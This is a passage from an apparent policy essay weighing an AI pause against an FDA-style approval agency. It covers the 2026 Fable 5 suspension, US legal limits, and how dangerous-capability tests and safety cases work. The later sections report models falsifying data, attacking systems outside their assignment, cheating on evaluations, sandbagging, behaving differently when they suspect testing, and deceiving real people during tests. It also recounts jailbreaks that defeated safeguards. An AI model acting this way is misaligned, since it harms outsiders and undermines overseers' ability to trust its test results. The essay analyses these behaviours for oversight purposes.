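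The two sides also disagree about who should be able to end the ban. In the 2024 bill, three officials could issue a permit within 60 days. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits, which Scher and colleagues think would protect the agreement from short-term pressure. An earlier version in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gave the decision to a council of 15 countries, where six votes could have been enough to change a limit with ten members present. Requiring both powers to agree is safer if at least one of them stays cautious. But if both wanted to resume the race, they could relax the limits together without any scientific finding that doing so was safe.

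The two sides also disagree about short pauses, if neither a lasting ban nor a strict agency is available. Bensinger would welcome almost any halt, because even six months would give governments more time to act. Manheim thinks a pause that simply expires could make matters worse, since companies would combine the advances they had saved up and capabilities might jump. He would prefer three years of steady progress with a 50% chance of keeping AI under control to a two-year pause followed by 18 hurried months with a 10% chance. These figures are illustrative, and someone who thinks the three years would almost certainly end in disaster anyway would see the choice differently.

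A long stop also makes it harder to gather the evidence needed to end it. If nobody may train more capable models, researchers have to develop their control methods on weaker ones, and those methods may not work on stronger models. Supporters of a total stop can reply that an agency would face the same problem, because someone would have to build a dangerous model before examiners could learn from it. One possible solution is MIRI's condition of a single monitored project, in which researchers would cautiously build stronger models under joint supervision. But its supervisors would have to decide when each new model was safe enough to train, and for that they would need the reliable tests that an approval agency lacks today.

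## The case against both a pause and an approval agency

A pause and an approval agency would both stop a developer from going ahead until officials allowed it. Opponents of both don't want officials to have that power over a general-purpose technology, but not all of them think AI is harmless. Belrose, for example, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but expects a pause to increase it.

### A product without a stated use

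Drug trials depend on a stated use, which frontier models lack. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, describes AI models as general-purpose tools with countless safe uses and some dangerous ones. No set of trials could cover all of these uses.

An agency could instead test for a short list of catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which matter however the customer plans to use the model. Drug regulation also allows some untested uses. About a fifth of American prescriptions are for purposes the FDA never approved, although a doctor has to judge each one.

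Tests for a model's dangers don't measure its benefits. The FDA can approve a toxic cancer drug because it can compare the side effects with the extra months patients live. An examiner who finds that a model gives hackers a little help has no comparable figure for its value to everyone else. If the agency ignored the benefits, it would refuse too many models. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to ensure that benefits outweigh catastrophic risks, but there is no accepted way to measure either.

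### What a delay would cost

Critics often cite drugs that reached American patients years late, and they expect an AI agency to cause similar delays for tools that read medical scans, flag rare diseases or find security flaws before criminals do. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argues that officials might refuse a useful medical model on a hunch that some of its advice would be wrong. The public blames officials for approving harmful products but rarely for delaying good ones, because the people those products would have helped don't know what they missed.

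*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. The comparison exaggerates the delay an agency would cause, because FDA review takes at most one of the drug's 10 to 15 years.

The delay from a fixed review time also doesn't grow from one model to the next. If every model spends 60 days in review, the public is always 60 days behind. Suppose again that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. The best public model would then handle tasks about 70% as long as it would without review. By the end of a two-year pause, it would handle tasks only a sixty-fourth as long as it would without the pause. Delay is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a prompt agency.

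Pause advocates can reply that existing models would stay on sale, and that hospitals and companies could still gain a lot by using them better. They also consider a delayed cure less serious than an irreversible disaster. But some patients would die waiting for the cure, so the comparison depends on how likely the disaster is.

### Safety research and the definition of "frontier"

Belrose thinks safety research depends on feedback. Researchers try a method on a real model, see what goes wrong and correct it. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to study, and she thinks the mostly theoretical work of that period achieved very little. A pause would again limit what researchers could test.

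She also doubts that officials could simply exempt safety research, because the same work often makes models more capable. One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to cause harm, but also much more useful. Belrose therefore expects officials to check safety experiments for their effect on capabilities, and to slow them as the FDA slows medical research.

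She is optimistic about alignment partly because developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She expects training to remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan wouldn't improve the model's answers. Critics reply that training corrects only what affects behaviour during training, so a plan to wait until release could survive.

Manheim's proposal would allow research on existing models, which are much more capable today than the GPT-4-level systems Belrose had in mind. For experiments that require training a new model, an agency could license a laboratory for a whole programme of work. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already register in a similar way. But Belrose considers experiments on models beyond the current frontier the most informative, and those would still need permission.

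Belrose also predicted that companies would exploit the definition of "frontier", for example by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Nvidia did something similar after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version with slower connections between chips that fell just outside the rule. Officials closed the gap a year later. An AI agency could also close such gaps if the statute let it revise its definitions, but AI can advance a lot during a year's delay.

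### Who would gain power

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Is Centralizing by Default* (2023) that AI will tend to concentrate power even without regulation. Today a government or company depends on many people, who can refuse orders, leak information or resign. AI systems should be easier to control, because their owners can retrain and freely experiment on them, and the systems have no legal right to resist. AI development also favours organisations that can afford enormous computing power.

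Pope thinks regulation could reduce this concentration or make it worse, depending on the details. An approval agency could easily make it worse by allowing only a few licensed companies, or the government itself, to build certain systems. Barnett's fear of a worldwide enforcement body is the same concern on a larger scale.

Opponents also expect established companies to cope best with an approval process, because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists. This matters less at the frontier, where training is expensive. A $10 million review would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion. Delay would hurt a newcomer more than the paperwork would. An established company can keep selling its previous model during a review, but a start-up with only one model would have nothing to sell.

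Some supporters of an agency would accept one dominated by the major laboratories. In the comments under Larsen's essay, Stein-Perlman wrote that such a regulator would probably still be better than none, because there would be fewer competing developers and the leading companies, if relatively careful, might make the others more careful too. Anyone who shares Pope's concern would see having fewer developers as a drawback.

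### Political control and the Fable 5 suspension

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that an official who can block a product can use safety as a pretext to hurt a company the government dislikes. Londoño thinks this is especially likely with AI because people use it to write and make images, so an official who chooses which models to allow also influences what people can say with them.

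His main example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to selected partners for defending computer systems. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

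On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter ordering it to bar access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

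The department used a procedure that lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the published letter, which cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, yet restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. According to the essay, it is doubtful that either covers a customer who types a question and gets an answer, because the customer never receives the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis was plausible but noted that export controls haven't traditionally covered the remote use of software. The House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

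The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) found no public explanation for the suspicion.

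Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

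On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the blog of the email company Paubox. The executive order Trump had signed four weeks earlier disclaimed any such approval process.

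### Retaliation or security?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In February, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its products because the company wouldn't let the military use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that those measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The ruling did not cover the export controls, but it makes suspicion about them more reasonable. Rozenshtein also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the controls.

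There is also evidence against a connection between the order and the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any connection, and an official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI delayed its full release, whereas Anthropic, according to the government, had refused a request to withdraw Fable. That could explain why only Anthropic received an order. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the dispute played a part, partly because the government gave so few reasons.

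The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank opposed to approval, warned that any future administration could use the same tool against any laboratory. Londoño called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", but he conceded that a system created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons, allow appeals and answer to legislators. His example therefore supports a law as much as it counts against an agency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private orders to individual companies.

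Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. In *AISN #75*, the Center for AI Safety saw a precedent for stronger action, since a government willing to block a model over its hacking ability could also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. Opponents can reply that a statute wouldn't necessarily remove the government's existing powers. Unless Congress also restricted export controls, a hostile administration would have two ways to stop a company.

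### Do safeguards against capture work?

Larsen proposed setting conflict-of-interest rules and publishing disagreements, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill added an appeal board and access to the courts. Drug regulation offers some evidence on how well such safeguards work.

Conflict-of-interest rules seem to have a modest effect. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that excluding outside FDA advisers who had financial conflicts would have made votes less favourable to the drugs in most cases, but wouldn't have changed which side won. Strict rules would also shrink the small pool of experts an AI agency could hire.

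A regulator can ignore published dissent. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that a key trial didn't show that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June. Three advisers resigned, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. The manufacturer abandoned it in 2024. The dissent was useful because another institution could act on it, but AI has no equivalent of Medicare to limit the use of a badly chosen model.

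Courts can overturn a political decision, but this sometimes takes years. In December 2003, FDA advisers voted 23 to 4 to let pharmacies sell the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. The agency's leaders refused. In 2009, a federal judge found that political pressure had distorted the process. In 2013, after the health secretary had overruled the agency's decision to lift the age limit, the same judge ordered the agency to remove the restrictions.

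Anthropic won court relief much faster in its dispute with the Pentagon, getting a temporary injunction in March 2026 and a permanent one in August, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The Fable order was harder to challenge because export-control law exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

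An independent technical panel could act faster than a court. If the law had required one to examine Amazon's report before the order or within a few days of it, officials would have had to defend their view of the jailbreak to experts. The panel's decisions would need to bind the agency, which could otherwise overrule them, as the FDA overruled its advisers on aducanumab. The panel should also be able to overturn approvals, since companies have no reason to appeal those.

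### What American law allows

Any general approval requirement would need a statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. An administration that tried to turn export controls into a permanent licensing system would risk losing in court.

Courts also defer less to agencies now. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a company that disputed the agency's definition of "frontier" or "substantial modification" could ask a judge to decide independently. Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, and judges remain fairly deferential to its technical findings. An AI law should therefore state explicitly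 that officials may set and revise the thresholds.

It would be harder to make the agency independent of the President. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't protect the single director of a powerful regulatory agency from being fired by the President. A President who wanted to punish an AI company could therefore replace an administrator who refused to help.

The First Amendment could be a larger obstacle. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that drug-style approval of AI would resemble an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, carry the burden of proof and submit to quick judicial review. Premarket approval puts that burden on the company. If courts treated AI models like films, they would probably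 strike down an FDA-style system.

Courts may not treat them that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what the code does. In an early ruling in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

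A review limited to hacking and weapons would be much easier to defend than one that considered a model's opinions, but officials would be tempted to consider them. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". An official with power over every release could apply a similar standard to the whole market.

### What opponents would do instead

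Most opponents still want the government to do something about dangerous AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* supports voluntary tests, technical standards, a rapid response to specific threats and early access for people who defend computer networks. Others would rely on lawsuits, public disclosure or laws against particular uses. Pause advocates see gaps in each approach:

| Alternative | How it works | What it leaves uncovered |
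|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims sue the developer | Harm greater than the company can pay for, or that leaves nobody to sue |
| Transparency | Developers publish their safety plans and test results | A danger that officials know about but can't stop |
| Defence against misuse | Defenders repair weaknesses before attackers find them | Biological weapons, and models that escape control |
| Rules on use | The law bans harmful applications | Harm from a model before it has any customers |

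Supporters of liability have tried to fill the first gap. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would let courts award extra damages when a company causes limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk while it still existed and had money. This works only if a small accident comes first and the victims can show how much worse it might have been.

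In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly for defence. They expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do, so they would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target. They also think restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a single failure could do more damage. The argument for defence is much more persuasive for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, since protecting people from a new pathogen takes far longer than repairing software.

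The attack on Hugging Face is an example of harm that rules on use don't cover, though approval before release would have missed it too.

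## Whether tests can tell a regulator that a model is safe

In 2023, *Pause For Thought* suggested that an AI regulator might test models for hacking, self-copying, bias and misinformation. Few such tests existed then. That September, Alaga and Schuett wrote in *Coordinated pausing* that they knew of no tests of whether a model could exploit software flaws or develop weapons, although OpenAI had paid outside experts to look for both abilities in GPT-4. Governments and companies now test for all these dangers, and also for the ability to do AI research, which *Pause For Thought* did not list.

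### What the tests measure

The most developed tests concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

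These networks were easy targets because Mythos Preview started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. It plans to add active defenders, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy for the best models. AISI's narrower hacking tasks have already become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks can't measure how much further its abilities extend.

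In spring 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights and keeping the copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models originally tested, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. All five models are now well behind the frontier. Testing the skills separately is safer than letting a model copy itself, but examiners have to guess whether the model could combine them.

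The best public evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Researchers asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks, some using AI models and the internet and others using only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI finished the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group. This is mildly reassuring, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a novice's chances. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in early 2026, and nobody has published a similar trial of those models. An agency that required such a trial for each model would often get the results after the model was obsolete.

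Developers test whether a model can do AI research by giving it tasks from their own work. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model looks for 41 bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model, scored 78%, which OpenAI considers below its threshold for concern. With only 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 89%, so the test can't reliably show that a model is just below a threshold in that range. In another test, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI acknowledges that success doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a frontier training run.

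Ordinary misinformation is easier to measure because errors are frequent. OpenAI replays conversations in which users flagged factual mistakes and counts how often a new model makes errors. This helps compare models, though it overstates the error rate in normal use. Bias is harder to measure because examiners first have to agree on what counts as biased.

### From a score to a decision

Before a score can lead to a decision, somebody has to set a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge and bases the thresholds on the scores of human experts:

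| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, since a model may refuse a question it could answer. Astra's multiple-choice score is above the threshold only because of this scoring rule. With three of the four scores above their thresholds, OpenAI treated the model as High.

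The thresholds for Critical, which covers helping experts create new threats, are much less certain. OpenAI set most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them. Astra was below all four thresholds. OpenAI also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

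A threshold also needs a safety margin. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can draw out everything that internet users will eventually get from a model. If an agency considers a model dangerous when it succeeds at some task half the time, and expects users to double the testers' success rate, the agency should act when testers reach 25%.

Developers also need to repeat the tests as a model improves. An early version of OpenAI's framework called for new tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the EA Forum. Effective compute includes gains from better methods. A developer would test about three times during a tenfold increase. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically require tests during training, before release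 and after release, and set conditions for halting development. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview are a good reason for an agency to approve an exact version, because a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable.

OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking ability show how the process works. Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used web browser to attack in a laboratory and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it broke through the protections of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

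Irregular, an outside laboratory, got less clear results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so an agency relying on its tests alone might have placed Astra below Critical. OpenAI's and Irregular's results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different and OpenAI had let Astra use up to 64 additional agents. But they show how much a classification can depend on testers' effort.

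OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical classification. It first strengthened its safeguards against misuse, began monitoring the model for harmful actions of its own, and decided that these measures were sufficient. The release therefore depended on a second judgement, about whether the safeguards were adequate, and this can be hard to check. AISI had earlier found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. An agency should not approve a model until it has tested the version that customers will receive.

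OpenAI set the thresholds for Astra, ran most of the tests and made the final decision itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, but neither set of rules requires an official to approve a model before release. An approval agency would make at least the final decision, and ideally set the thresholds too.

### Coordinated pausing

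Alaga and Schuett proposed a much stronger response to a dangerous result. If a model failed a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer would stop training and deploying it. The developer would do the same with similar models, restrict access to any already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be told and would also pause work on similar models.

During the pause, the developer would isolate the model, find out why it had failed and add safeguards, ideally under outside supervision. Work would resume only when the model met a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this threshold could be stricter than the one that triggers the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

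"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme, which rely respectively on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor and the law. It finds the shared auditor particularly promising, because this version offers some independence and companies might accept it. In the legal version, a regulator would enforce the pause and decide when work could resume.

A regulatory pause would begin before anyone had found a dangerous model, whereas a coordinated pause begins only when a test reveals one. A coordinated pause therefore spares developers an unnecessary halt if their models are safe, but if the tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody pauses. Alaga and Schuett consider it crucial to avoid such misses, yet they also want a high threshold because stopping several companies is so disruptive, and it is hard to achieve both aims. They leave open how similar two companies'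 models must be for one model's failure to stop work on the other. They also note that a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

### What a number of runs can show

Testers can miss a dangerous ability because they make too few attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. Testers would need nine attempts to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%, and thirteen to bring it below 1%. An attacker who can keep trying would have a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

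The 30% is uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, five attempts would miss the ability about 70% of the time. Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could also be luck, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely.

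It takes far more runs to show that harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose that a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent runs. The highest rate of harm that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*:

| Runs without a harmful act | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts possible in a million uses |
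|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Some of Astra's tests were large enough to give fairly low upper bounds on how often it misbehaves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' records. An automated monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour, or about 630 per million. None received the most severe rating, so the plausible upper bound for that category is about 55 per million if the monitor misses nothing.

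All these bounds assume that the test runs resemble real use. Three hundred runs of the same ten tasks reveal little about how a model would behave on an eleventh, and its behavior can differ greatly between tests. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to solve extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, but Astra never did. When AISI then put Astra in a different simulation, it attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when AISI stated more explicitly that the model wasn't allowed to use the internet.

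OpenAI warned that its result of zero didn't prove that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's result showed that the warning was justified. An agency should therefore spend part of its budget on situations the developer hasn't seen, even if this leaves fewer runs of each.

### Why behaviour in use may differ

Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51% of samples. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it was well aligned.

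A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects an examiner to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. Astra often considered that AISI's simulation might be fake, so it might not have made some of its 60 attacks on a real network. But in earlier incidents, models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignment.

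There is some evidence that Astra's improvement is real. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising a test in only about 10% of cases. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This method can exclude only the cases in which a model writes down its suspicion, but the result suggests that tests built from real work are better than invented scenarios. To build such tests, an agency would need access to companies' usage records, with protection for the people whose work those records contained.

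A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 AISI exercise, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team couldn't reliably identify them using ten detection methods. An agency that found a frontier model surprisingly weak would need to compare it with earlier versions before accepting the result.

Testers can miss some of a model's abilities even when the model is honest. Users may discover better prompts, connect the model to new tools or let it work for longer. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrower hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. On the simulated network it allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The same model might therefore pass a short safety test and fail a longer one. An agency could base its testing budget on what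 a criminal group or hostile government might spend.

A model's score also depends on how testers count attempts in which it cheated. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and METR published three estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, each counting the model's cheating differently. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 would score 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 62.5% if testers discard the 20 attempts.

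For a regulator, no single way of scoring cheating is always right. Copying an answer found online doesn't show that a model can do the task. But breaking into the scoring system takes hacking skill, and counting it as a failure could make a dangerous model look weak. An agency should publish the amount and type of cheating alongside the score.

A model's memory of its training data can also inflate its scores. Astra got 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but in one task it failed to use the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, so its lead didn't come only from memory.

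### Tests that affected outside systems

More than once in 2026, models under test acted on real people and systems outside the test. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, AISI disclosed an incident in one of its own hacking evaluations. RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) reports that the agents, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took unauthorised action and tried to deceive real people.

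AISI is one of the most experienced public testing bodies in the world, so carelessness by companies can't be the whole explanation. In October, AISI described how it had tightened security for its evaluations and acknowledged some work remained.

An agency that tested every frontier model before approval would run many dangerous tests, often without the model's usual safeguards, because those safeguards hide what it can do. The agency's laboratory could then become one of the riskiest places to use the model. The law could require a separate safety check before the most dangerous tests, including the agency's own, much as drug companies need permission for human trials. Outside specialists could check that the test computers were isolated, and someone with the power to stop the model immediately would have to watch it. The law should also specify who compensates victims and require the agency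 to report incidents.

The order of the tests matters too. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required new models of Astra's class to pass behavioural tests before its staff can use them widely. An agency could likewise require a model to pass such tests before giving it difficult hacking tasks. Passing wouldn't guarantee that the model would behave well, but a failure would be a good reason not to go on to the hacking tasks.

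Isolating a model during a test makes the test safer but less realistic. In AISI's simulation for Astra, other AI models generated the responses of the computers Astra tried to use, so it couldn't reach anything real. But Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. The agency would have to accept some loss of realism, at least in hacking tests, because a perfectly realistic test could harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

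### A passed test and a safety case

A passed test shows only that a model did or didn't do certain things under certain conditions. A safety case needs an argument that the evidence as a whole shows the model is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such cases, but want to rethink the foundations of the versions proposed for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

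The easiest safety argument to make is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. AISI published a template for such arguments in 2024, using hacking as the example. The developer breaks an attack into the skills it requires, tests the model on each, and argues that the tests were hard enough and the testers tried hard enough. This can work well for a model that fails even simple tasks. OpenAI couldn't make this argument about Astra, because its own tests had shown that the model had dangerous hacking abilities.

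A safety case for a model like Astra has to rely on its behaviour and its safeguards. Suppose the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a filter blocks 99% of those it accepts, and a monitor stops 99% of the rest. If the failures are independent, only one harmful request in a million gets through. But if a single jailbreak defeats all three, every request that uses it gets through. Testing each layer separately could produce excellent results without revealing this weakness. A good safety case has to address the possibility, and examiners can then look for a single attack that defeats all three.

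Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. AI companies will be tempted to make the same assumption after spending billions of dollars on a model. An agency should therefore pay independent experts to argue against each safety case and publish their objections, except where the details would help attackers.

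In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. This would cover the training and internal use that approval at release misses. The developer would have to argue from smaller models and earlier versions of the same model, so the evidence would be weaker than for a finished product, but it should be better than what is available before training starts. Officials could require a new case at fixed points, for example each time effective compute doubled, and stop the run if the latest version had abilities that the developer hadn't predicted in the previous case.

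Such a rule's power to restrain developers depends on who judges the case. If developers approved their own, the rule would add a useful written explanation to what they already do. Training would stop by default only if an agency had to accept the case and the developer couldn't make a convincing argument.

### Refusing a model and approving it

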